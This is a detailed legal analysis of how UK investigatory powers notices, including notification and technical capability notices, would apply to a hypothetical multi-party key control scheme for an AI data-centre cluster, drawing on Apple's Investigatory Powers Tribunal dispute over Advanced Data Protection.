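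It is less clear when the duty begins. Section 258A(1) refers to the operator's "proposals", which probably include a plan with a budget and a launch date but are unlikely to include an engineer's sketch. Under subsection (9), the operator must give notice a reasonable time before it makes the change. For key control, that most naturally means before it switches the control on, since ordering the chips affects nobody's access to data. An operator could therefore sign the contracts before giving notice, as long as it left enough time before the switch-on. Under the guidance, however, operators should give "as early an indication as possible", and an operator that spends the money first risks the government using its other powers.

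### Applying the test to the example scheme

Suppose the data centre's operator has a notification notice that names its AI cluster, and neither exemption applies. Every variant requires agreement from three of the five keyholders, but the variants differ in what needs that agreement.

Under **Variant A**, which limits jobs, the chips will not run a very large job until three keyholders approve it. The operator can still look up customers, copy their stored files and hand over its logs as before. This variant therefore probably has no effect on access to data, in which case the operator has nothing to report. Key control is certainly "new functionality", but that does not require notice unless it has a material effect.

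The best argument for reporting variant A is that the keyholders could refuse to let an intelligence agency run a very large job on the cluster. Regulation 3 covers help that a national security notice may require, and the Home Office's policy statement gives the example of providing services or facilities to assist an intelligence service. The argument would be strong if the operator already had such a notice requiring it to provide computing power. Otherwise it depends on help that nobody has asked for, and it fits poorly with the explanatory note's reference to existing capabilities.

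**Variant B: limits on altering the system.** The operator needs three approvals to alter the software that runs the cluster. This stops it from quietly removing the limit on large jobs, but it may also get in the way of a warrant. An operator might modify its system to intercept communications, or install a tool that copies one customer's data to help with an equipment interference warrant. It could not do either alone if the work involved the protected software. The keyholders could refuse or take too long. They might also ask why the change was needed, and the operator may not be free to tell them.

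However, the operator may never need to alter that software. If it can copy a customer's files with ordinary administrative tools that the keyholders do not control, variant B does little or nothing to reduce its ability to comply with warrants. An operator that receives very few warrants could also argue that any reduction is immaterial.

The sensible way to judge whether a change affects the operator's capability to help is to compare the help a warrant could obtain before the change with the help it could obtain afterwards. The operator might also argue that a warrant can require only reasonably practicable steps. Once variant B is running, the operator can't practicably alter the system alone, so no warrant can require it to, and its capability to give the help it owes is unchanged. This argument is circular, and it would excuse almost any change that made help impossible, including the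 added encryption that the guidance treats as potentially relevant.

A ministerial statement also supports a broad reading. Dan Jarvis told a Commons committee that companies must not "unilaterally remove the use of powers to investigate terrorists" by changing their technology (Hansard, *Draft Investigatory Powers (Codes of Practice, Review of Notices and Technical Advisory Board)*, 2025). He was describing the government's general aim rather than defining a relevant change, and a court would normally consider the remark only if it found the wording ambiguous.

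Variant B is therefore probably a relevant change if the operator carries out warrants, or would expect to, by altering software that the keyholders control. If the operator relies on other means, it probably has nothing to report. An engineer could design the scheme with this in mind.

Under **Variant C (shared decryption)**, the operator can decrypt its customers' stored data only if three keyholders agree. If it could previously decrypt the data alone, the scheme changes its ability to provide the content of communications, which is one of the four kinds of change that regulation 3 lists. If the scheme also covers the operator's logs, it changes the operator's ability to provide communications data too.

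Regulation 3 concerns the operator's capability, and an ability that depends on three independent bodies is not really the operator's own. The operator could reply that the data remains available because it can still decrypt with the keyholders' help, and the keyholders' contracts might oblige them to approve whenever a valid warrant requires it. But even keyholders who always honoured their contracts would add delay.

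The operator would have a much better defence if its customers already encrypted their data with keys that only they held. It could not have read that data before variant C, so it would lose no access. The number of warrants also matters, but a complete loss of access to stored content would be hard to call immaterial unless investigators had almost no use for that content.

### Whether 40 corporate tenants are more than 10,000 persons

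Even variant C would not be a relevant change if the operator qualified as small. Suppose its only customers are 40 companies that rent the cluster. Each company has 300 employees with accounts, 12,000 in total, and one company runs a chatbot with two million users. The operator serves 40, 12,000 or more than two million persons, depending on how one counts.

The strongest argument for counting only the 40 companies comes from the structure of the Act. A company is a person in law, and the operator has agreed to serve 40 of them. The Act's definition of a telecommunications operator also distinguishes someone who controls a system from "another person" who uses it to provide a service. On that view, the chatbot company serves the two million users, and the Home Secretary can give it its own notice if it has helped with warrants before.

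The argument for a larger number is that a telecommunications service consists of access to a system and the means of using it, and the 12,000 employees plainly get both. A larger number would also fit the purpose of the exemption. A wholesale network that carried calls for 40 phone companies could handle half the country's traffic, and it would be strange to exempt it as a small operator.

Other wording in the legislation does not settle who receives the service. Section 258A(6) requires the Home Secretary to consider the likely number of "users", whereas the exemption refers to "persons". The two words are equivalent despite this difference, because *The Investigatory Powers (Disclosure of Statistical Information) Regulations 2018*, made under the same Act, define a user as a person to whom the operator provides a service.

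It is also unclear whether people abroad count, but they probably do. The Open Rights Group's *Selective, secret consultations have no place in open Government* describes the equivalent threshold for technical capability notices as 10,000 "UK users", but the wording of the 2018 Regulations does not support that limit. The threshold refers only to "persons", while another paragraph refers expressly to "persons in the United Kingdom".

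On the text alone, 40 is the better answer as far as the chatbot's users are concerned, because the chatbot company stands between them and the operator. The employees are a closer case, especially if they log in to the operator's own platform. An operator in this position would be unwise to rely on the exemption without raising it during the consultation on its notice. There is no known public ruling on this point, and one may take a long time to appear, because an operator that disputes the count is not allowed to reveal that it has a notice.

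## Secrecy and oversight, and how the Apple case tested them

An operator that receives a notification notice must keep it secret, and no judge has to approve the notice first. The operator can complain to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, the court that hears claims about the state's use of surveillance powers. But it has no right to the formal review that recipients of the other three types of notice can request.

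Apple's dispute with the Home Office over encrypted iCloud storage is the best public evidence of how this kind of secrecy works in practice. The dispute is about a technical capability notice rather than a notification notice, but the Act imposes secrecy on both in nearly the same words.

### What the operator must keep secret

Section 258A(8), which the *Investigatory Powers (Amendment) Act 2024* inserted, bars an operator from disclosing "the existence or contents of the notice" to anyone without the Home Secretary's permission. The ban also applies to anyone "employed or engaged" for the purposes of the operator's business, so it covers contractors as well as staff. It has no end date and applies to an operator "to whom a notice is given", so it probably continues after the Home Secretary has revoked the notice.

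According to paragraph 10.16 of the Notices Code, the Home Office keeps operators' identities secret partly because criminals who knew what investigators could get from one company might switch to another. Publicity might also harm the company's business. The concern about criminals is weaker for a notification notice than for a technical capability notice, because a notification notice gives the company no new ability to help investigators. But criminals who learned of a notification notice could still infer that the company had already helped under the Act, since only such companies can hold one.

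The secrecy covers only the notice, so an operator could announce that it was installing key control and publish the whole design. But it could not say that it had reported the plan under section 258A, or that it was delaying the launch to give the Home Office reasonable notice.

The ban also starts only when the Home Secretary gives the notice. During the consultation beforehand there is no notice to disclose, so the operator could in principle warn its business partners that one might be coming. But the Home Office would probably ask for a confidentiality agreement before it said much, and other secrecy laws might apply.

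Some internet companies have tried to get round secrecy rules with a "warrant canary", a regular statement that the company has received no secret orders, which it stops publishing once it receives one. That would be risky here, because readers are meant to understand what the statement's disappearance means, so a court could easily treat the omission as a disclosure.

The Home Secretary can enforce the secrecy by seeking an injunction, as with the duty to report. An injunction works well against a disclosure that officials hear about in advance, but it is much less useful once the information is public.

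### Who the Home Secretary can let the operator tell

Paragraph 10.19 of the guidance gives examples of people whom the Home Secretary might allow an operator to tell:

- someone who is helping the operator to carry out the notice, such as a company that runs its systems
- another operator, if the retention of data or the upkeep of a technical capability is likely to affect its services
- an oversight body or, exceptionally, a regulator
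- a legal adviser, for actual or possible legal proceedings
- other operators that hold retention, technical capability or national security notices, so that they all carry them out consistently.

The Home Secretary can approve other disclosures in advance. An operator does not need that approval to tell the Investigatory Powers Commissioner or another Judicial Commissioner that it has a notice.

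The list surprisingly includes legal advisers. Section 258A(8) has no exception for them, so if the guidance is right, an operator needs permission before it can show the notice to outside solicitors. The Act's separate secrecy rules for warrants do expressly exempt legal advice. A Home Secretary would struggle to defend a refusal of permission, because the Act allows the operator to bring a claim and a court would be reluctant to make it do so without a lawyer. But the example covers only legal proceedings. An operator is most likely to need advice on whether it must report a planned change, and there may be no proceedings in prospect when it asks.

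The examples that involve other operators seem to have been written with the older notices in mind. Two companies that each hold only a notification notice could not rely on those examples to discuss with each other what counts as a relevant change, although the Home Secretary could approve this separately.

Corporate groups may also have difficulty. If a British subsidiary holds the notice, its American parent appears to count as another person, so the subsidiary would need permission to tell the parent's board. Section 258A sets no test for the Home Secretary to apply when deciding whether to give permission.

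### What the keyholders could know

If the operator in the example scheme holds a notification notice and plans to install variant C (shared decryption), it must tell the Home Secretary about the plan. Without permission, it can't tell the keyholders that it had a duty to notify the Home Secretary.

The keyholders do not fit any of the specific examples in the guidance well, because they are not helping the operator to comply with the notice and need not be operators or regulators themselves. The operator would have to ask for special approval, ideally during the consultation, before the notice is issued. The Home Secretary might let it tell one security-cleared person at each keyholder, but could also plausibly refuse, particularly if a keyholder is a foreign organisation or a campaign group.

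The keyholders might want the operator to promise by contract to tell them about any government order affecting the cluster. A court would not enforce that promise if the Act forbade the operator to disclose the order. A careful lawyer would therefore limit the promise to disclosures the law allows, but then the keyholders could learn nothing from the operator's silence, because it would be silent whether or not it had received a notice.

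A keyholder might also find out some other way. If the operator pays the keyholder to examine requests, the keyholder is arguably "engaged" for the purposes of the operator's business and would then have to keep the secret too. A keyholder that an outside body appoints and pays is probably not engaged. Section 258A(8) would then not stop it from publishing the news, just as it would not stop a newspaper, though other secrecy laws might.

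### Safeguards for the operator

The table compares the safeguards for notification notices with those for the other three kinds.

| Safeguard | Retention, technical capability and national security notices | Notification notices |
|---|---|---|
| Home Secretary must consider the notice necessary and proportionate | Yes | Yes |
| Home Secretary must consult the operator first | Yes | Yes |
| Judicial Commissioner must approve the notice | Yes | No |
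| Judicial Commissioner must approve a variation that adds obligations | Yes | No |
| Operator can refer the notice for review | Yes | No |
| Notice lapses after two years unless renewed | Yes | No |
| Operator can complain to the Tribunal | Yes | Yes |

There is a reasonable case for lighter safeguards on notification notices, which do not by themselves give investigators anyone's data or stop an operator from launching a product. If the Home Secretary reacts to a report by proposing one of the stronger notices, a Judicial Commissioner still has to approve that notice.

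But a notification notice is still a considerable burden, because it can make a company reveal confidential product plans months before launch and it imposes the same secrecy as a technical capability notice. The judge who later considers a stronger notice will not decide whether the company should have had to reveal those plans.

The most important difference is probably that a notification notice has no review. An operator that objects to a technical capability notice can refer all or part of it back to the Home Secretary, who must then consult a Judicial Commissioner and the Technical Advisory Board. In the meantime the operator need not comply with the part it has referred. A notification notice normally takes effect as soon as the operator receives it, and complaining to the Tribunal does not automatically suspend it.

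This does benefit the operator, because the review freeze applies only while a review is under way. An operator that challenges a notification notice can therefore still make its changes, as long as it reports them.

A notification notice also has no expiry date or fixed review date. Paragraph 14.29 of the guidance requires the Home Secretary to revoke a notice that is no longer necessary or proportionate, but section 258B provides only that the Home Secretary "may" revoke it. An operator could therefore remain under a notice for many years because nobody had reviewed it.

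For each of the other three notices, the guidance includes a reminder that the Home Secretary should consider the public interest in the integrity and security of telecommunication systems, but its chapter on notification notices does not. This omission is particularly relevant to key control, which is a security measure. The Home Secretary must still consider "any other effect of the notice on the operator", so an operator that feared a leak of its security plans could raise this during the consultation.

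Section 21 of the 2024 Act extended the Tribunal's jurisdiction, including its power to quash a notice, to notification notices. The Tribunal is independent and can demand the government's documents, but it is slow. Privacy International, a campaign group, brought its claim over the Apple notice in 2025, and the parties don't expect a full hearing until 2027. An operator that complained about a notification notice might well report and launch the change before the Tribunal decided anything.

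In theory, people other than the operator can also complain, as Privacy International did, but a keyholder or customer would first have to learn there was something to complain about.

### The Investigatory Powers Commissioner's role

The Investigatory Powers Commissioner inspects the public bodies that use surveillance powers and has full access to their documents and systems. It is not entirely clear that this role extends to notification notices.

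Paragraph 15.7 of the guidance, which covers oversight of the notices regime, mentions only national security notices as part of the Commissioner's duties under section 229(3). It adds that Judicial Commissioners will consider the renewal of notices, but notification notices never need renewing. Section 21 of the 2024 Act set out the Tribunal's role in detail but did nothing similar for the Commissioner.

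The Commissioner can probably examine notification notices anyway. Section 229(1) covers public authorities' functions relating to interception, communications data and equipment interference, and a notification notice is meant to preserve an operator's ability to help with those activities. It would still have been better for Parliament to name section 258A, because this is the one notice that no judge approves beforehand.

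The Commissioner's annual report is the obvious place for the public to learn whether the Home Office is using the power. The power came into force in June 2025, so the report for that year is the first that could cover it. The Prime Minister can remove material before publication, after consulting the Commissioner. A Commissioner who disagrees can tell the Intelligence and Security Committee, a group of parliamentarians that oversees the intelligence agencies.

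Section 258A does not require anyone to publish the number of notices. A yearly total would not identify any operator, and it would at least show whether the Home Office had kept to its forecast of a relatively small number of companies.

### Apple and the first notice

iCloud, Apple's online storage service, encrypts customers' files. Under the standard settings Apple keeps the keys in its own data centres, so it can decrypt files when a warrant requires it. A customer who turns on Advanced Data Protection keeps the keys for backups, photos, notes and most other files only on their own devices. Apple then can't read those files, though it still holds the keys for email, contacts and calendars. This goes further than variant C of the example scheme, where the operator can still decrypt data if enough keyholders agree.

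On 7 February 2025 the *Washington Post* reported that the Home Office had given Apple a technical capability notice. According to *The Ticker Tape* (Keenan and Basri, 2026), the reported order required Apple to be able to provide access to data protected by the feature anywhere in the world. *The Times* then reported that Home Office sources had confirmed the order.

Later that month Apple withdrew Advanced Data Protection in the UK without explaining why. The Record pointed out that the law would have prohibited Apple from explaining if the reason was a technical capability notice. Apple said that it had never built a backdoor into its products and never would. Its customers could see that the feature was gone but had to rely on newspapers for the likely reason. The keyholders in an AI scheme could find themselves in a similar position.

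The withdrawal is still in force. According to *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026), new users in the UK could not turn the feature on as of 21 November 2026, while people elsewhere could. UK users who had already turned it on will eventually have to turn it off to keep their iCloud accounts, but Apple had not set a deadline.

Apple also challenged the order in the Tribunal. The Home Secretary argued that the existence of the claim was secret and that the hearing should not appear in the daily court list. The Tribunal listed it anyway, without naming the parties, and heard the arguments on 14 March 2025.

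On 7 April, in *Apple Inc v Secretary of State for the Home Department*, Singh and Johnson (2025) rejected most of this secrecy. Press Gazette reported that they did not accept that revealing the "bare details of the case" would harm the public interest or national security. The public could now know that Apple was suing the Home Secretary about the power to give technical capability notices, but nobody had yet officially confirmed that Apple had received one.

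Privacy International and Liberty, a civil liberties group, brought their own claim with two individuals. The Tribunal planned to hear the cases on "assumed facts". When the truth is secret, the parties agree on a set of facts, and the court decides in public how the law would apply if they were true. According to Privacy International's *PI Apple TCN Challenge*, the Tribunal planned a seven-day hearing on this basis for early 2026 and refused WhatsApp's application to join the case.

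### The American claim and the second notice

The US government had meanwhile objected strongly to the order. On 19 August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then US Director of National Intelligence, announced on X that the UK had "agreed to drop its mandate" for access to the encrypted data of American citizens. The British government did not confirm this.

Ten days later, a court filing came to light that still described an order covering iCloud customers anywhere in the world, according to Computer Weekly's *Court dismisses Apple's appeal against Home Office backdoor*. This does not necessarily contradict Gabbard. The filing may have described the original order, and because the case was due to proceed on assumed facts, it is not a reliable guide to what the Home Office was demanding at the time.

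On 1 October the *Financial Times* reported that the Home Office had issued a new order in September, aimed at British users. The Tribunal then dismissed Apple's claim, later describing the reason only as a "change of circumstances". Keenan and Basri infer that American pressure had led the Home Secretary to withdraw and reissue the notice, or to alter it substantially. That is the most natural explanation, since it fits both the newspaper report and Gabbard's announcement, but there is no official account.

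If the second notice covers only British users, Apple may already have given the Home Office much of what it wanted, because most British customers no longer have access to the feature. The main exception is customers who turned it on before Apple withdrew it.

Members of the public could not get an answer through freedom of information law either. In February 2026, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which decides disputes about information requests, ruled that the Home Office could refuse to confirm or deny that it held the requested information about the Apple notice (ICO, *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)*, 2026). The ICO relied on the exemption for matters relating to security bodies, which does not require the government to show that an answer would cause harm.

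Apple brought a second claim in July 2026. Liberty (2026) said on 4 August that the campaign groups had learned of the claim from a Tribunal order, and described it as a challenge to the Home Secretary's powers to give these notices. The groups' own case was due for a full hearing in December, but at a preliminary hearing on 17 September the parties agreed that December was no longer practical. The main dispute at that hearing was whether the government still had to acknowledge the notice.

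### Why the Tribunal confirmed the notice

On 19 November 2026 Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson (2026) confirmed that the Home Secretary had given Apple a technical capability notice. According to Keenan and Basri, no court had previously confirmed a specific surveillance order against the government's wishes.

The government relied on its policy of neither confirming nor denying such reports. The policy works only if the government applies it consistently. If ministers denied false reports and said nothing about true ones, people would learn to read silence as confirmation. The policy is sensible, and it can give the government a good reason to refuse to confirm something harmless in itself.

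The law also favours the government more than the result might suggest. The Tribunal's rules absolutely prohibit it from disclosing information in public if that would damage national security. In its April 2025 judgment, the Tribunal held that it was "bound to accept" the Home Secretary's assessment of the damage unless that assessment was irrational or otherwise legally flawed. The Administrative Court Blog's *Hoisting the flag while briefing the press* (2026) notes some tension in the case law, because another Tribunal decision says the Tribunal makes the assessment itself, giving great weight to the government's view.

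However, judges defer to the government only as far as they can trust how it reached its conclusion. The Tribunal took this principle from a 2025 High Court case in which the Security Service (MI5) had given false evidence. The same case established that a party relying on "neither confirm nor deny" must tell the court about any arguable departure from that policy, including whether anyone authorised it.

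The Home Office's evidence was not very convincing. Its witness said the government had kept to the policy throughout, but *The Times* and the *Financial Times* had both cited government sources. The Home Office replied that it had investigated the reports and identified no government source, but it gave no details of the investigations. It also produced no assessment showing that the April 2025 disclosures had done any harm.

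The judges found that the briefings had taken place and that ministers, senior officials or special advisers had authorised them (Stanciuc, 2026, *UK can't keep its Apple encryption order secret, tribunal rules*). No witness admitted this, so the finding was an inference, but it is persuasive because the stories quoted several officials over several months and the government had offered so little to explain them.

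Shortly before the hearing, US Senator Ron Wyden and Congressman Warren Davidson told the Tribunal in a letter that the British government had allowed Apple to brief the US Attorney General, the Vice President and their staff, but had expressly prohibited it from discussing the details with Congress. The Tribunal treated the permission to brief American officials as a second clear departure from the policy.

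The episode also shows how much control the power to permit disclosure gives the Home Secretary. The government could let Apple speak to the people it was negotiating with, while keeping the same information from legislators likely to criticise it. Section 258A(8) would allow the same with a notification notice. For instance, the Home Secretary could let a data centre tell one keyholder but not the other four.

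The judges concluded that by this point "anyone with even a passing interest" in the subject knew about the notice. They observed that Google's chatbot would give the answer to anyone who asked. Official confirmation would therefore tell a hostile state or a criminal nothing useful that they didn't already know, and the Home Secretary had failed to show that confirmation would harm national security.

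The contents of the notice are still secret. The Tribunal accepted that publishing everything would damage national security, but it did not accept that every detail had to stay secret. It will decide later what it can release. It also gave two judgments that the public can't read, and Apple can't read one of them.

A government spokesperson then said that Apple had helped investigators for years and that the notice simply required it to "maintain the ability to do so" (quoted in Martin, 2026, *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*). This understates what the notice would require for accounts that use Advanced Data Protection, because Apple cannot currently read the files it protects and would have to acquire that ability.

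### Would the same reasoning help an AI operator?

A company that rents out AI chips probably could not defeat the Home Secretary's claim to secrecy as Apple did, unless its notice had already leaked. Apple won because the press had covered the story for almost two years, with help from people in government. A notification notice to an AI chip rental company would attract far less attention, and would not usually lead it to withdraw a feature from millions of people. If nobody had briefed a newspaper, the Home Secretary could truthfully claim that confirming the notice would reveal something new, and the Tribunal would have little reason to disagree.

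The operator might still avoid complete secrecy. In March 2025, before deciding whether Apple's case could be public, the Tribunal was willing to list the hearing without naming the parties. It could list a challenge to a notification notice the same way, so the public would at least learn that someone had brought a challenge.

The government can also protect a secret by giving up the case. As Martin reports, the Tribunal acknowledged in April 2025 that the government can withdraw or settle proceedings rather than depart from its policy. The government would often lose little by doing this in a case about a notification notice, because the Home Secretary could revoke the notice and later give the operator another, as section 258B expressly allows.

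### The hearing on whether the notice is lawful

The Tribunal has not decided whether the Home Secretary acted lawfully in giving Apple the notice. The parties expect a full hearing in the first half of 2027.

According to Stanciuc, the Tribunal can decide two of Apple's five grounds of challenge entirely in public. One of those two is whether the power extends to interception outside the UK. This suggests that the power's territorial reach still matters to Apple, even though the second notice reportedly concerns only British users.

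The other ground, which matters more for key control, is whether the government can use a technical capability notice to regulate the security that a company offers its customers. If Apple wins on this ground, the Home Secretary could still require an operator to report variant C in advance, but might no longer be able to use the most obvious power to stop it.

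## Powers the government could use after being notified

When an operator reports a planned change, the Home Secretary can ask questions and argue, but cannot use the notification notice to stop the change. Under paragraph 14.22 of the *Notices regime code of practice*, the Home Secretary must use one of the three older notices to intervene, which each need a Judicial Commissioner's approval.

For the example scheme, the government would mostly choose between a technical capability notice and a national security notice. A technical capability notice could probably prevent variant C, in which the operator can decrypt its customers' data only if three keyholders agree, but probably not variant A, which only limits the jobs the chips will run. A national security notice has vaguer limits and might cover variant A, though there is no known public ruling on this. A retention notice can require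 the operator to keep communications data in a form it can send to investigators efficiently, so this power matters only if the scheme also restricts access to the operator's logs.

When the government acts matters almost as much as which power it uses. If the Home Secretary gives a technical capability notice before the operator switches on variant C, the operator must normally leave it off while challenging the notice, which can take 180 days. If the notice arrives after the operator has switched on variant C, it stays on during the challenge.

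### What a technical capability notice can require

The Home Secretary can give a technical capability notice only to ensure that an operator is able to help with interception, equipment interference and bulk acquisition warrants, and with authorisations for communications data. That list doesn't include national security notices, so the Home Secretary can't use a technical capability notice to keep an operator's computers available in case the operator later has to lend them to an intelligence agency under a national security notice.

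The notice can contain only obligations that appear in the 2018 Regulations. Those most relevant to key control are obligations to be able to

- intercept communications and hand them over within one working day of receiving a warrant, unless the notice allows longer
- obtain and disclose communications data without undue delay
- let investigators interfere with equipment to obtain communications, equipment data or "any other information", within a period that the notice sets
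- remove encryption that the operator, or someone acting on its behalf, has applied, or let investigators remove it
- do all this while minimising the risk that unauthorised people learn of a warrant.

The operator can also have to build, modify or maintain whatever systems these capabilities need.

These provisions all concern getting information out of a system. Nothing in the Regulations requires an operator to run a computation for anyone, so **variant A** looks safe. The Home Secretary would have to show that a limit on very large jobs stopped investigators from obtaining data, but copying a suspect's files does not require a very large job.

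**Variant B**, in which the operator needs three approvals to alter the cluster's software, is more exposed. If the operator would carry out warrants by altering that software, the Home Secretary could require it to remain able to do so within the time limit, and approvals that usually take a week would be too slow.

The secrecy obligation also creates a problem for variant B, because asking five outside organisations to approve an unexplained change may itself reveal that a warrant has arrived. The operator could mix such requests with routine ones, or the Home Secretary could allow the operator to tell vetted staff at each keyholder about the warrant. But keyholders who approve changes without knowing the purpose do not provide much of a check.

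Variant B could still work with an exception for investigators. Engineers might be able to separate the software that limits large jobs from the software that handles customers' files, and give the operator free access only to the file-handling software. If they can't, the exception would also let the operator remove the limit on large jobs.

**Variant C** is the most exposed to a notice, because the Regulations expressly cover the removal of encryption. A notice would not ban the scheme outright, since paragraph 7.6 of the Notices Code requires the operator to be able to remove the encryption when a warrant arrives but lets it leave the encryption in place until then. The operator might comply by keeping a spare key, which would defeat the purpose of the scheme, or by signing up keyholders who promise to approve every valid warrant within a working day. The Home Secretary might accept the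 second arrangement, but would then depend on organisations that the notice does not bind.

If the data centre serves no more than 10,000 persons, only the obligations about communications data apply. Variant C could then cover customers' stored content, but perhaps not the operator's logs.

### From a report to a notice

Before giving a technical capability notice, the Home Secretary must consult the operator, including on the design of any system it would use to comply. There is no minimum period for this consultation. Under the guidance, informal talks are expected to start long before a notice, with intelligence agency staff taking part. The operator can refuse to take part, and the Home Office said in 2023 that it wanted operators to keep that freedom. But silence would not block a notice, because asking for the operator's views very probably counts as consulting it, even if it doesn't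 reply.

Section 255(3) lists what the Home Secretary must then consider:

- the likely benefits of the notice
- the likely number of users, if known
- whether compliance is technically feasible
- the likely cost
- any other effect on the operator.

If the notice would require removing encryption, the Home Secretary must specifically consider how feasible that is and what it would cost. Section 2 adds wider considerations, including whether less intrusive means would be enough and the public interest in secure telecommunication systems.

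Before variant C is running, feasibility and cost both favour the government. The operator can already decrypt the data on its own, so it complies by changing nothing. The government also contributes to the cost of compliance.

The operator's better arguments are about the effect on its business and on security. Customers may have chosen the data centre because no single company could read their data. Thieves could also steal a spare key. These arguments are reasonable, but they might not outweigh evidence that past warrants had been useful.

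The Home Secretary could act more quickly if the operator is already subject to a technical capability notice. If that notice requires the operator to be able to decrypt customers' data, switching on variant C would probably breach the notice, and the Home Secretary could ask a court for an injunction straight away. If the notice covers the cluster but not decryption, the Home Secretary could vary it after consulting the operator again and getting a Judicial Commissioner's approval.

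### Who applied the encryption

An operator can be required to remove encryption only if it applied the encryption itself or someone else applied it on the operator's behalf. This rule probably covers variant C, even though the keys are split among independent organisations, because the rule depends on who encrypted the data, and the keyholders' independence affects only who can decrypt it.

In the most likely design, the operator's own machines would encrypt each file, and the scheme would split the key into five shares, any three of which could rebuild it. The operator would then have applied the protection itself, even if it gave the shares away, so the words "on behalf of" are not needed.

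They would matter if someone else did the encrypting. Suppose the five keyholders set up a non-profit company whose servers encrypt the data before the data centre stores it. Under paragraph 7.7 of the Notices Code, protection applied on an operator's behalf includes protection that a contractor applies to a service the operator offers its customers. The non-profit would fit that description well if the operator hired it.

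I doubt a court would accept an argument from the keyholders that, because they are there to restrain the operator, they can't be acting on its behalf.

An outside security firm may also have instructions to refuse some of its client's requests, and it still works on the client's behalf.

But if the customers hired the non-profit themselves, the Home Secretary could not make the operator remove the encryption. The operator would be storing data that the non-profit had encrypted for the customers, much as if the customers held their own keys. The outcome is less clear if a regulator appointed the non-profit and required the operator to use it, because the operator would not have chosen the protection, but the non-profit would still be protecting the operator's service.

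### When removal is reasonably practicable

The other limit is that removing the encryption must be reasonably practicable for the particular operator. The 2018 Regulations state this condition for cases where the operator removes the encryption itself, but not where it lets investigators do so instead. The guidance applies the condition to any obligation to remove encryption, so the difference probably has no effect.

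Before multi-party key control is switched on, the operator would struggle to rely on this limit because it can already decrypt the data. Afterwards, it has a credible argument, because it no longer has a complete key and no order to the operator can force three independent organisations to supply one.

However, the operator could still ask the keyholders for help and, with their approval, decrypt the existing data and re-encrypt it under its own key. It could also store all new data under its own key, which needs nobody's approval unless variant B also protects the storage software. A notice can require an operator to modify its systems, so the Home Secretary could probably require it to store new data this way even if the old data stayed inaccessible. An operator that combined variants B and C would be much harder to compel.

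The Home Secretary might also consider giving a technical capability notice to a keyholder to secure the data centre's capability. But the keyholder would itself have to be an operator or be planning to become one, and the notice could require it to remove only encryption applied by it or on its behalf. Most keyholders would not meet both conditions.

Investigators may also be able to use Part III of the Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000 against the keyholders. It lets them require a person who has the key to lawfully obtained encrypted data to disclose the key or the readable data. The Act's definition of a key includes data that works only together with other keys, which seems to cover a keyholder's share. The operator could argue that this power is a less intrusive alternative to a technical capability notice. The Home Office would reply that using the power is slow, alerts the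 keyholders and may be useless against those abroad.

### What a national security notice can require

Section 252 gives examples of the steps a national security notice can require, but the list is not exhaustive. The examples include providing services or facilities to help an intelligence agency work "more securely or more effectively", and doing whatever is needed to deal with an emergency.

Another example is helping with anything an intelligence agency does under a law other than the 2016 Act. Privacy International (2023) quoted this condition from the section in its response to the consultation on notices. The Notices Code's summary omits the condition, which makes the power look slightly wider than it is.

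The notice binds only the operator that receives it. The government could give one to the company running a UK data centre, but not to an American chip maker with no presence in the UK. An operator can receive a notice even if it has never helped investigators before, and small operators are not exempt. A new consortium could therefore receive one as soon as it counted as an operator. That might be before it had any customers, because it would already control the cluster's network.

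The main restriction is that a notice's main purpose cannot be something that requires a warrant or authorisation under the 2016 Act or certain other surveillance laws. A notice can include such a step as a minor part of a larger task, but someone must still obtain the warrant or authorisation. For example, an operator providing a secure phone service to an agency might have to obtain some communications data in the process, and that would need its own authorisation.

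This makes a national security notice a poor tool against variant C. The Home Secretary could correctly argue that only decrypting data requires a warrant, not keeping the ability to decrypt it, but the only reason to keep that ability is to use it under warrants. Officials applying for a national security notice must also explain why no other power would achieve the same result, and a technical capability notice is designed to require this kind of ability.

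### Whether it could reach control of computation

The restriction is much less of an obstacle in variant A, because nobody needs a warrant to run a job on their own chips. An order about which jobs the chips can run would therefore not avoid the need for a warrant. So the notice may be more useful against a control on computation than against a control on data.

The government could most easily defend an order requiring the operator to run particular jobs for an intelligence agency, or to keep part of the cluster outside the scheme for those jobs. Computing power is a service or facility in the ordinary sense of the words. An emergency could justify a similar order. For example, if the government needed the cluster to model the spread of a dangerous disease and the keyholders would not approve the job, the Home Secretary would have a strong case for an exception.

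An order not to install key control at all would be more ambitious. Paragraph 9.6 of the Notices Code would support such an order, because it contemplates asking an operator "to refrain from doing something they might otherwise do". Privacy International also reads the power broadly, and warned that notices could require changes affecting all of a company's users or stop a company from fixing a vulnerability. It wanted the powers restricted, but the wording of section 252 does allow that reading.

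However, the guidance mentions refraining in a passage about secure communications for the intelligence agencies, and guidance cannot widen the Act. A court might also be reluctant to read a power over telecommunications operators as a general power over what computers do. Proportionality is probably the bigger problem, because if the government is concerned that an agency might need the cluster, it could reserve some capacity and let the operator restrict the rest.

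So the notice can probably secure computing power for the state, but it is doubtful that the notice could ban variant A entirely. The government would have a stronger case for a ban if it could show that the scheme itself threatened national security, for instance because three foreign keyholders could shut down a cluster that the armed forces relied on.

Section 252(8) makes whatever the notice requires lawful for all purposes. An operator that had promised the keyholders not to run large jobs without their approval could therefore obey the notice without acting unlawfully. But the operator would still lack the approvals, and if the chips will not run without them, a notice that arrives after the switch-on may be impossible to obey. The guidance requires a realistic prospect that the notice will bring the expected benefit, so the Home Secretary might have to order a change to the hardware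 instead.

### How the review freeze works

Under *The Investigatory Powers (Review of Notices and Technical Advisory Board) Regulations 2018* (2018), an operator that considers any requirement of its notice unreasonable has 28 days from the day it receives the notice to refer it for review.

The operator does not have to comply with the part of the notice it has referred. But until the Home Secretary has reviewed the notice, section 257(3A), added by the 2024 Act, bans changes that would have "a negative effect" on the operator's capability to help with any warrant, authorisation or notice (section 257(3B)). The Home Secretary can enforce this ban through the courts.

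The freeze covers all the services and systems that the notice's obligations relate to, even if the operator has referred only one paragraph of the notice for review. An operator that objects only to a reporting requirement might therefore have to postpone an unrelated encryption project on the same system. It can still make changes that don't harm lawful access, and the guidance allows routine security patches. It must keep obeying warrants.

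A 2024 Home Office policy paper describes the aim as keeping the "status quo". An operator that provided lawful access before it received the notice must keep providing it during the review, but does not have to build anything new. The switch-on date matters so much because the freeze preserves whatever access exists, even if that is very little.

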